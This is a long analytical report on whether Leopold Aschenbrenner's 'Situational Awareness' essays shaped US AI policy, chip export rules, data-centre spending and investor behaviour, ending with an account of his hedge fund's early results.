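Events before June 2024 rule out the strongest version of the claim that Aschenbrenner pushed Washington into a race. By then the United States had been restricting China's access to AI chips for more than a year and a half, and the White House had held its exercise. The essays may still have helped make AGI a subject of public policy debate. In 2022 officials privately discussed AGI as something that might happen, and by November 2024 a bipartisan commission was publicly asking Congress to fund it. The essays appeared between the two, and the Harrises at Gladstone thought the essays had brought the idea into the mainstream.

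The commission's internal drafts could show whether its proposed programme for AGI came from the essays. If an outline from May 2024 already included the programme, Aschenbrenner did not inspire it. If it first appeared in a July draft whose covering email linked to the essays, his critics would have the proof they lack. Kuiken could also say where he got the idea.

This evidence gives more support to the view that Aschenbrenner expressed existing beliefs, which until now was best supported by people in AI labs, not in government. Sullivan's exercise shows that at least some senior officials took AGI seriously in 2022, but it doesn't show that many did, or that they expected AGI by 2027. Even in October 2024, Sullivan was telling officers that experts disagreed about whether progress would continue. If Aschenbrenner was expressing existing beliefs, it is also hard to explain why the commission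 made AGI its top recommendation in 2024 and not in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. Either Kuiken's arrival or the essays may explain the timing.

The commission fits the third account fairly well, since it asked for a race and a Manhattan Project but left out almost everything Aschenbrenner wanted to go with them. Sullivan does not fit it at all. He avoided talk of AGI and superintelligence in his speech, but the memorandum he launched dealt with spies, electricity and the testing of advanced models, which were among Aschenbrenner's main practical concerns. In the autumn of 2024, the officials whose policy most resembled the essays used less of their language than the commissioners did.

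## Whether later US policy followed the essays' programme

Since January 2025 the US government has done much of what Aschenbrenner wanted on power plants and data centres. It has also approved sales of advanced chips that he would probably have blocked. It has not started the Project, although in 2026 it began to intervene in the labs' business far more than before.

The table compares Aschenbrenner's seven recommendations with what officials did. "Adopted" means that federal policy came to match a recommendation, whether or not the essays influenced it. "Reversed" means that officials did the opposite. The last row covers chip export controls, which were not among the seven, because he praised them and his plan depended on keeping a lead over China.

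| The essays' programme | What the government did | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Locked-down labs | The AI Action Plan sought high-security data centres for military use; an executive order set up voluntary government tests of new models | July 2025; June 2026 | Partly adopted |
| 2. Very large clusters in America, none in Gulf autocracies | Biden and Trump both sped up building at home; Trump's officials approved chips for the Gulf | January and July 2025; November 2025 | Partly adopted (reversed on the Gulf) |
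| 3. A fast power buildout | Trump eased environmental reviews and dropped a clean-energy requirement | July 2025 | Adopted |
| 4. A coalition of democracies | Trump promoted exports of American AI to the whole world | July 2025 | Not adopted |
| 5. The Project | Trump launched the Genesis Mission for AI in science; officials discussed owning shares in AI companies | November 2025; June 2026 | Not adopted so far |
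| 6. Labs working with the armed forces | The Pentagon signed contracts with leading labs, then broke with Anthropic | 2025; 2026 | Adopted, except for Anthropic |
| 7. A lead spent partly on safety, then a settlement with China | Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails | September and November 2026 | Not adopted |
| Chip export controls | Trump scrapped Biden's last export rule and opened the way for sales to China | May 2025 to January 2026 | Reversed |

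### Data centres and power

Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. In the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), he argued that building AI in America would help keep "powerful future systems" away from adversaries. Aschenbrenner had given much the same reason for building AI clusters there. Biden also told agencies to lease federal land for data centres, according to the order's entry in AGORA (2025), a database of AI laws. Aschenbrenner had proposed this as well.

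Biden and Aschenbrenner disagreed about fuel. Biden required clean energy for the new data centres. The policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out in ChinaTalk's *Energy* that developers could use natural gas only if they captured the carbon, and that they could not install carbon capture quickly enough. Aschenbrenner thought gas was the obvious answer. In *Situational Awareness*, he calculated that about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of gas plants could power even a 100-gigawatt cluster, and wrote that climate commitments were among the main obstacles.

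Trump's first AI order, on 23 January 2025, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order does not mention AGI. Trump left Biden's infrastructure order in force for six months, then revoked it on 23 July, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a compilation of federal law. The White House replaced it with an order that offered loans, grants and tax incentives to large data-centre projects and directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews. The new order covered equipment including gas turbines.

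This is the closest match between the essays and later policy, but it is weak evidence of influence. Trump had campaigned on producing more oil and gas and cutting regulation, so he did not need the essays to persuade him. Biden's order gave reasons closer to theirs, although the methods in Trump's order were closer to what the essays proposed.

Trump's officials went directly against Aschenbrenner's advice on the Gulf. He had asked in his interview with Patel, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?", expecting the answer to be no. In November 2025 the administration authorised 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. A data-centre campus under construction in the Emirates should eventually draw 5 gigawatts, half the power of the largest cluster he expected anywhere in 2028.

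### The Action Plan and its main writer

The AI Action Plan, the administration's main AI document, came out on the same day as Trump's data-centre order. The plan's main staff writer was Dean Ball, a policy analyst who spent five months in the White House. Ball later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was an 80 or 90 per cent chance of superintelligence within 20 years, and that the world was on course for it in five to ten years or a little longer. Aschenbrenner expected it somewhat sooner.

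Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Ball expected it to change the world more slowly, because intelligence alone does not replace equipment. He said the government's problem was getting the armed forces to use AI at all. Connecting all their hardware could take 15 or 20 years, and some nuclear submarines will stay in service into the 2050s. If Ball is right, a lead of a few months matters much less, and the case for a crash programme is much weaker.

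In June 2026, Ball said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he had written the plan for the officials of 2025, most of whom did not expect AGI, and for the same people a little later, when they might be 30 or 50 per cent "more AGI pilled", meaning more convinced that it was coming. He hoped they would then reread the plan and see it differently. He now thinks he should have said more plainly that it was about general-purpose AI agents. He left out most questions of AI governance, partly because he thought his colleagues were not ready for them.

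This makes the plan hard to use as evidence of what the administration believed. Its references to AGI reflect what Ball thought his readers would accept, so someone who counted them might conclude that nobody involved took the idea seriously.

Ball said one passage sounded very much like a "Leopold Aschenbrenner idea". He described it as an oblique reference to the military seizing the country's data centres in a crisis and linking them together. The published wording is much milder, and recommends agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing in a national emergency. Still, this is the best textual link between the essays and a Trump administration policy, because Ball, who drafted it, made the comparison himself. He did not say he took the idea from Aschenbrenner, who had written only that the Project should "use every GPU we can find".

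Ball does not want the Project. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a government monopoly on the most advanced AI could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever was president. He accepted that the government could in principle use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to commandeer computing power, but he thought it wouldn't because the state and the labs need each other. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he said this, so he had a professional interest in the labs' independence, though he had opposed most AI regulation for years.

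Other parts of the plan contradict the essays. It encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Aschenbrenner thought that releasing the most advanced models this way would hand superintelligence to China, and he would have allowed open release only for models a couple of years behind the leading ones. He also wanted high-security data centres for the labs themselves, whereas the plan’s were for military and intelligence work.

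Ball's superiors were less interested in AGI than he was. In August 2025, less than three weeks after the plan came out, Sacks wrote on X that the "doomer narratives", in which one leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, had been wrong. He argued that the best models were clustering at similar levels and that companies kept overtaking one another. Sacks was rejecting the part of the forecast that makes a national race urgent, since a country can hardly gain a decisive lead if no company can. Krishnan rejected the whole idea that AGI was imminent.

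Vice President Vance was more open to the idea. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government might have to pause AI development, he wondered whether China would pause too, and worried about what would happen to Americans if it did not. His question is close to Aschenbrenner's argument, but he named *AI 2027* rather than "Situational Awareness".

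Ball estimated in June 2026 that officials had carried out 30 to 40 per cent of the administration's plan, some of it in classified settings where outsiders cannot check. He credited career civil servants and junior political staff. He said cabinet secretaries do not necessarily read every strategy document and tend to react to events. If senior officials were not consulting their own administration's plan, they were probably not working from essays published under the previous president either.

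### Chips and allies

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the chip export rules that Sullivan had previewed in October 2024. The rules gave close allies nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips, capped sales to most other countries and continued to block sales to China. This sorted countries into groups a little like the circles Aschenbrenner had sketched. The Trump administration scrapped the rules in May 2025.

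According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The next month, US officials began to judge licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. China then discouraged its companies from buying the chips. Ball attributed this mainly to national pride in building a domestic chip industry, and assumed that Chinese labs were begging their government for access. The policy may therefore have reduced America's lead less than Aschenbrenner would have feared, but only because China discouraged the purchases.

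Trump also signed an order on exports on the day of the Action Plan. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) sought customers for American AI and called for the world to adopt American technologies, standards and governance models. Aschenbrenner had also wanted to share the peaceful benefits of AI widely, but in exchange for a promise not to build superintelligence.

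No countries formed an alliance to build AGI. The nearest equivalent is Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips and minerals that the State Department launched in December 2025. Helberg, by then an under secretary of state, led it. Japan, South Korea and Britain joined, which fits the inner circle of allies Aschenbrenner proposed, but so did Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The members did not agree to pool their research.

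In June 2026 the administration treated allies more harshly. With about 90 minutes' notice, it imposed export controls on frontier models, the most capable ones, for all non-Americans. Anthropic withdrew its new model, Claude Fable, from all users. Ball said Europeans had long told him they feared America would turn off the models when it got angry, and he had spent months assuring people abroad that it would not. The official explanation changed several times. The last one was Anthropic's decision to give access to SK Telecom, a company from South Korea, which Aschenbrenner had wanted in his inner circle of allies. By November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

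### The government's reach into the labs

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is the programme that sounds most like the Project. In his order, Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project. But the order, as quoted in Mind War's *Strange Attractor*, promised "an integrated AI platform to harness Federal scientific datasets", which would train scientific models and help automate research. The Energy Department's laboratories run the mission, and the leading AI companies remain competitors and control their own models.

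Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars. By May 2026 it had approved nothing on that scale, and it had not increased the $50 billion in the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to revive American chipmaking. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the original Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4 per cent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today.

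In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration to change minds in Washington, and one of his two examples was AI that could hack critical systems on its own. He thought the mood would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. This was a good forecast. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking, and by Ball's account, senior officials suddenly felt they had to act.

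On 2 June 2026, almost exactly two years after the essays came out, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

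The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) calls the order a significant shift in the federal approach. Ball worried about its secrecy. He thought the public might end up not knowing which models existed or what standards they had to meet, while about 20 officials, most with little knowledge of AI, improvised the rules.

The order gives the intelligence agencies a regular role in the release of AI models, which Aschenbrenner would have welcomed. But companies take part voluntarily, and Trump expressly ruled out using the order to create a licensing requirement. Aschenbrenner wanted the NSA to attack the labs' defences continually to find out whether China could steal a model, but the order has the agency test how dangerous a model would be to others. A lab could therefore cooperate fully and still leave its own secrets badly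 protected.

That same week Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that senior officials had discussed taking government stakes in the main AI companies, and that Altman had suggested OpenAI could give up shares voluntarily. Aschenbrenner thought the Project might take one of several forms, including a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. Owning shares would give the government money and perhaps some influence over the companies, but it would not put their researchers to work on a common programme.

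The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over who should decide how the armed forces use AI. The company had held a $200 million defence contract, and Claude was the first AI model authorised for classified networks. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

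Aschenbrenner's principle partly supports the Pentagon. He had written that a private chief executive should not have the final say over what he expected to be the most powerful military weapon, and that the constitutional chain of command was the only one that had proved itself. But he wanted the government to bring the best labs together, and the Pentagon was driving one of them out. Ball called the designation an "own goal". Other agencies kept using Claude, and the NSA reportedly accepted the limits that the Pentagon had rejected.

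He had also argued that courts and laws would restrain a government that controlled AI. They have done so unevenly. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the original designation by two votes to one.

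The episode most like the Project came in early December 2026. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the labs said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

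Aschenbrenner had compared the labs' position with that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. In Situational Awareness, he estimated that only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the details of a given breakthrough. A small team reporting to the NSA is close to what he had in mind. But he wanted to protect the methods for building AI, whereas the NSA was reportedly worried about something AI had discovered. Any government would want to know about flaws in the codes that protect its secrets, whatever it thought about AGI.

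In 2026 the government acted more like a regulator and a demanding customer than the builder of a national project, but its behaviour does resemble Aschenbrenner's account of how the Project would begin. He predicted that officials would be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 from the government for his work on fission. A believer in the essays could see the June order as a similarly small first step towards the Project, while others could see it as an ordinary response to better hacking tools. Events up to December 2026 don't show which reading is right.

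### Talks with China

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios called it a dialogue on "super intelligence" in its headline. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

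Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, so it is unclear whether China understood it the same way.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner explained his doubts about an early AI safety treaty by contrasting it with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. Those agreements left each side with thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, both sides would know that a country might win outright by cheating for that long.

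The 2026 talks do not test this argument, because neither country is known to have accepted a limit that would slow it down. A channel for reporting incidents is useful to both even if they are racing. Agreeing to keep humans involved in military decisions is a small concession when the difficulty, as Ball says of the American forces, is getting them to use AI at all.

The talks depart from Aschenbrenner's timetable. He would have offered China a settlement only once America was clearly going to win. Trump opened talks while the contest was still going on, after approving the chip sales. Ball had told 80,000 Hours that Trump was perhaps the most dovish president on China that America would have for quite some time, and more willing than Biden to make a deal. Such a president is unlikely to lead a crash programme to defeat China, but he might reach an agreement that Aschenbrenner thought impossible.

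### Scorecards and deadlines

Of the several assessments of the essays' forecasts, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* covers the political ones in the most detail. It judged most of them unfulfilled or reversed: the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and chip controls had loosened. The facts support all four judgements. But its evidence stops at 21 May 2026, twelve days before Trump signed the June order, so it misses most of the government's new involvement in the labs.

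The scorecard also judges Aschenbrenner's forecast of the Project by a stricter standard than his own. It describes the Project as the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history, and marks him down because the government did not invoke the Defense Production Act. He had allowed for a much looser arrangement, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, and his forecast did not depend on that law. By his standard, the government has come further than the scorecard implies, though still not far. The scorecard's criticism of his coalition forecast is stronger, because he had expected the administration to be drawing its allies together, but it was using AI policy as leverage over them in trade negotiations.

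Claude compiled another scorecard in March 2026 at its creator's request. A reader objected that it at first gave too little space to the rivalry between America and China. The reader saw no sign of the arms race central to Aschenbrenner's argument, and argued that Chinese labs only imitated other companies' models, that China had not yet produced a capable chip, and that its government had not launched a cyberattack to steal AI labs' models or methods. A third scorecard, updated by its maker as evidence comes in, still lists both AGI by 2027 and the Project as open.

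Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Chinese companies came much closer to the leaders in that time, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* attributes this to published papers and reverse engineering, not to stolen models. If so, locking down the labs would have protected them against the wrong danger. That conclusion may be premature, because a successful theft can stay secret for years.

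The other main dates are still ahead. Aschenbrenner expected the Project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, AI to be rapidly improving itself by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. He gave no separate date for the coalition, which he expected to form as part of the Project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* suggests that a different administration might tighten export controls and so vindicate some of his political forecasts by 2028. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, so his administration will have to start the Project if it is to begin on Aschenbrenner's schedule.

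## Whether the essays moved spending on computing

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about construction have come true faster than his forecasts about government. He expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026. Goldman Sachs puts the figure at 0.9 per cent of global GDP, or a little over $1 trillion. He predicted the boom but underestimated its size. However, he may also have helped cause it by persuading people with money to build sooner or on a larger scale.

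### What companies spent and when they decided to

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet account for most of the boom. Calcbench's *CapEx* (2026) reports that capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and machines) by more than 1,100 public companies rose 14.9 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. Without those four companies, it fell 3.4 per cent. If the essays caused much construction, they probably did so by changing minds at the four companies or among their financiers and suppliers.

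| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $155 billion | slight fall |
| 2024 | $251 billion | up 62% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | up 66% |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (companies' forecasts in October) | up 73–78% |

These figures come from Charles Fitzgerald's newsletter Platformonomics. The first is from his mid-year update, *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the next two are from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The last is from the *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) for the third quarter, when the four companies spent a record $210 billion. The figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* has almost the same totals up to 2025 and also shows the small dip in 2023. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts the 2025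 total lower, at $359 billion, perhaps because Fitzgerald includes equipment that companies acquire through long leases.

Epoch AI added Oracle to the four companies and found that their spending grew by about 72 per cent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The growth began about a year before the essays came out. Epoch fitted a single curve to the whole period, so its estimate doesn't show whether the pace changed in June 2024. The annual figures suggest that growth sped up a little afterwards, so the essays could have had some effect.

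The essays could have affected spending least in the first year or so, because data centres take a long time to build. Aschenbrenner wrote that a buyer might wait a year for chips, and much longer for power, land and permits. According to Platformonomics, Google needed more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up its building noticeably. Most of the spending in 2024, and probably much of the spending in 2025, followed from decisions that executives had made before they could have read the essays.

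Several very large plans and forecasts were public by then. In December 2023 the chip company AMD forecast a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027. The next month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his company was buying 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In February 2024 the press reported that Altman wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand the supply of computing power, and many people mocked the figure.

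In March 2024, The Information's *Microsoft and OpenAI Plot $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer* made public the plan most like the clusters in Aschenbrenner's essays. Executives at the two companies were planning an American data centre, called Stargate, with millions of specialised chips. It would cost about 100 times as much as some of the biggest data centres then running, and Microsoft would probably pay for it. The executives saw it as the largest of a series to be built over six years. Aschenbrenner cited press coverage of the plan in the essays as evidence that the investments he forecast were "already in motion".

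The $500 billion Stargate that OpenAI announced in January 2025 was a different plan. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, OpenAI's partners were the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment company MGX, and the spending would take four years. The name and the idea of an enormous American site for OpenAI were older than the essays. The new backers and the fivefold increase in cost came later, so Aschenbrenner could have influenced those. But OpenAI also had a more ordinary reason to look for new partners. In late 2024, while Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their relationship, Microsoft slowed its building and gave up leases on gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The backers would also have had to ignore Aschenbrenner's warnings about Gulf money if they had taken their plan from his essays.

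Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft intended to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, and that Meta would build a $10 billion site in Louisiana. Microsoft's financial year began in July 2024, less than a month after the essays appeared, so the company had presumably settled much of that budget before they were published.

The companies' latest commitments are larger still. At the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion in future purchases and had another $152 billion in obligations, including leases yet to begin. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing that November, according to Fortune. Executives signed many of these contracts long after June 2024, so the dates alone can't rule out that the essays influenced them.

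### Executives' decisions

Goldman reported that technology founders had shared the essays with great urgency and that Aschenbrenner was talking privately with chief executives. She did not name the executives or describe any decision they made as a result.

Meta is the most likely place to find one. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who helped start Aschenbrenner's fund with their own money, both later worked there. Goldman (2026) noted in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that Gross was now one of the leaders of Meta Compute, the company's AI infrastructure team. Meta's capital spending rose by 84 per cent in 2025, a larger increase than at any of the other three.

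Zuckerberg's reasons for spending also sounded like Aschenbrenner's. In remarks quoted in *OpenAI Shows Us the Money*, he said it would be "very unfortunate" to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He argued that if superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built for five, the company would be badly placed for the most important technology in history. His argument rests on when superintelligence will arrive, and would make sense even if customers weren't yet asking for more computing power.

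Still, Zuckerberg had ordered those 350,000 chips months before the essays came out, and Meta's spending had already risen by 40 per cent in 2024. Gross probably backed the fund because he agreed with its founder, Aschenbrenner, and he could have brought the same beliefs to Meta without the essays.

Amazon and Google, which account for more than half of the four companies' planned spending in 2026, have given investors more conventional reasons for it. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and in October 2026 his count for both was zero. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported strong cloud growth at Alphabet and Microsoft. If customers are buying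 as much computing power as these companies can build, that demand is enough to explain the spending, although executives may also be thinking about superintelligence without telling shareholders.

### Investors and the fund's followers

The best story about Aschenbrenner's influence on other investors dates from January 2025. When DeepSeek released R1, a cheap Chinese model, people wondered whether AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed, and shares in chip companies fell sharply. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge-fund investor, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman, his fund's research director, were already following DeepSeek and thought the market was overreacting. They bought shares while others sold. After an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine," a major technology fund reportedly kept its own shares.

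Duncan had put his own money into Aschenbrenner's fund and was advising it, so he had an interest in telling the story. The published account also doesn't name the technology fund. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Aschenbrenner's fund lost money in the sell-off before recovering. The anecdote is still believable, and it suggests that within eight months of the essays, some professional investors were treating Aschenbrenner's opinion as a reason not to sell. But they were trusting him to interpret that week's news, which is different from being persuaded by the essays. And if the technology fund had sold its shares, other investors would have bought them, perhaps at a slightly lower price, and the companies would have had just as much cash to build with.

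By 2026 Aschenbrenner had many more followers. Large US investment managers must list certain US-traded holdings every quarter on Form 13F, and people on social media studied his closely. In May, shares in T1 Energy, a renewable-energy manufacturer, rose more than 20 per cent in one session after investors learned that his fund had bought some. The fund also bought shares in HIVE Digital Technologies, whose executive chairman thanked Aschenbrenner in a commentary on the website of the broker Interactive Brokers.

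Some people copy the filings automatically. The app Autopilot began offering a portfolio based on them in March 2026, and customers had put about $32 million into it by late July, according to *5,000 investors still copy the AI trader who blew up* (Stanciuc, 2026). After the fund's near-collapse in July, customers withdrew $3 million to $5 million, but more than 5,000 people stayed, with about $28 million. The four big technology companies, at their third-quarter pace, spend that much in less than 20 minutes.

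A rise in a company's share price also does not necessarily lead to new data centres. When followers buy T1 Energy's shares, they buy them from other investors, so the company receives no money. The higher price adds to construction only if the company then sells new shares or borrows on better terms, and spends the money on building. Even then, total construction may not increase if equipment is scarce. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that buyers were waiting up to six years for large gas turbines, and that manufacturers had sold all they could make through 2027. A power company with a higher share price might get its turbines sooner, but other buyers would have to wait longer.

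Money that goes directly to companies is better evidence. Aschenbrenner's fund joined a funding round for Anthropic in February 2025 and another for the cloud-computing company Fluidstack, and both companies could spend the money on computing. Other investors would probably have supplied Anthropic's share anyway, since later investors valued the company far more highly. It is less certain that they would have done so for Fluidstack, but the trading firm Jane Street invested in it alongside the fund.

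AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, which gave some idea of how much companies' building plans depend on investors' confidence. *Drei Monate nach dem Notverkauf* (Voss, 2026) was already describing losses in October. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, The Next Web reported, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. According to Reuters, investors were worried about how companies would finance AI and whether it would be profitable. They also feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Technology shares were still under pressure in mid-November, according to *13F-Filing* (Klotter, 2026).

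The companies barely changed their spending plans. In late October, the top of their combined forecast for 2026 was $740 billion, down from $745 billion in July. Microsoft had cut its own forecast because suppliers were delivering capacity late, and Meta had raised the bottom of its range. Amazon and Google both said they would spend considerably more in 2027. But the companies gave these figures and plans before the worst day of the sell-off, so their next forecasts will be a better test.

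Investors may also matter more from now on. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four companies had $62 billion left between them after operating costs and capital spending, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter. The companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of profits, but if spending keeps rising they will have to borrow more. A lender who expects AGI soon might accept risks that other lenders would refuse, so Aschenbrenner's ideas could have an influence on construction that they didn't have in 2024.

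### Data centres as a national interest

Officials have supplied little of the money for the boom, and even Stargate is a private plan, but they can speed up or slow down building through their control of land, permits and power lines. Biden's infrastructure order of January 2025, which expressed concern about keeping powerful AI away from adversaries, is the best sign that anyone in government had accepted Aschenbrenner's reasons for building in the United States. But Bloomberg had reported in September 2024 that OpenAI was pitching enormous data centres to the White House, so Biden's officials could have got the idea from a company that wanted to build them.

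Even if the essays influenced the order, the order came too late to explain much of the growth up to 2025. It could have had more effect since then, because power is now one of the main limits on building. But companies have been finding their own ways around the shortage. Meta ordered ten gas plants for a site in Louisiana, and Microsoft joined Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 in a 5-gigawatt project in West Texas. States also had their own reasons to help. In the week of the Stargate announcement, South Carolina and its state-owned power company were reportedly trying to revive a giant nuclear project to meet growing demand.

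### Whether the boom needed the essays

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a plausible theory of how a text like Aschenbrenner's could attract money. It argues that promises about AGI give investors a vivid picture of an uncertain future and a fear of missing out on it, and that their investment then helps to bring about the promised technology. The paper calls this "deep hype" because the promised future is too vague and distant to check. That fits the essays only partly, since Aschenbrenner gave dates and amounts that anyone could compare with events. The theory also applies at least as well to Altman, who had been making promises about AGI for years and had far more to do with raising the money.

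Competition between the companies can explain the boom without the essays. ChatGPT showed that huge numbers of people would use AI. Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, saw this first and raised its capital spending by 45 per cent in 2023. By April 2024 its customers wanted more AI computing than it could supply. Google, Amazon and Meta then had to spend more or risk falling behind, and each increase put pressure on the others. Executives could make these decisions using only their own sales figures and their rivals' announcements. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with real foresight, but adds that a reader of specialist chip research and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of his infrastructure forecasts. The people who controlled these budgets were already reading those sources.

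This argument is very strong for 2024 and fairly strong for 2025. It is weaker for 2026, when companies were making commitments so large that their beliefs about the next decade must have mattered as well as their current sales. It also can't exclude an effect that was small relative to total spending. Epoch puts the yearly growth rate between 66 and 78 per cent, a difference of about $30 billion when applied to 2024's spending. If the essays had brought forward $5 billion of construction, an extraordinary result for a 165-page text, the effect would be undetectable in the totals.

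Only evidence from inside the companies could reveal an effect of that size. If Meta's directors had approved a budget for 2026 in the spring of 2024, then raised it that autumn after reading a paper that relied on Aschenbrenner's timeline, that would be good evidence that he changed what Meta built. So would a SoftBank memo that used his forecasts to justify the larger Stargate, or testimony from Gross that the essays changed how much he urged Meta to spend. A memo that only quoted the essays would be weaker evidence, because people often look for a quotation after they have decided. The most important evidence would be the amounts companies planned to spend before and after the essays. Since a few companies do most of the spending, a few dozen people probably know whether the essays changed it.

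## What the hedge fund shows about its founder's beliefs

Aschenbrenner gave his hedge fund the same name as his essays, Situational Awareness, and many people have judged the essays by its results. The fund gained 439 per cent in the first half of 2026 and lost about two thirds of its value in July. It is also evidence of what Aschenbrenner himself believes, because investing on the assumption that AGI will arrive by 2027 loses money if the assumption is wrong, while writing it carries little risk. His revealed beliefs, meaning those suggested by choices that put money at risk, may therefore differ from the ones he states. But a trade is evidence of a belief only if someone who disagreed would have traded differently.

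### From launch to forced sale

Four Silicon Valley investors provided the first money: Friedman, Gross, and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Patrick Collison had reportedly met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got to know him after reading one of his blog posts. They put in about $225 million in late 2024, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), a DaveManuel.com breakdown of the fund's filings. Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, puts the amount at just over $100 million at the launch that November. The backers may have paid in stages, which would explain the difference.

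One investor asked Aschenbrenner why he was starting a hedge fund rather than a venture capital firm, which would have bought stakes in start-ups. Aschenbrenner said AGI would affect the world economy so much that only the most liquid markets would let him take full advantage of it, the investor told Goldman. He bought shares in chip, power and data-centre companies. He also shorted companies he expected AI to hurt, borrowing their shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. These included the software firms Salesforce and Intuit, according to The Free Press' *how to lose 35 billion*.

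The fund gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of 2025. In its first filing that year, it reported options on $459 million of Intel shares, which rose over the summer after the US government and then Nvidia invested in the company. Aschenbrenner may have anticipated that rise, but it did not depend on AI research being automated.

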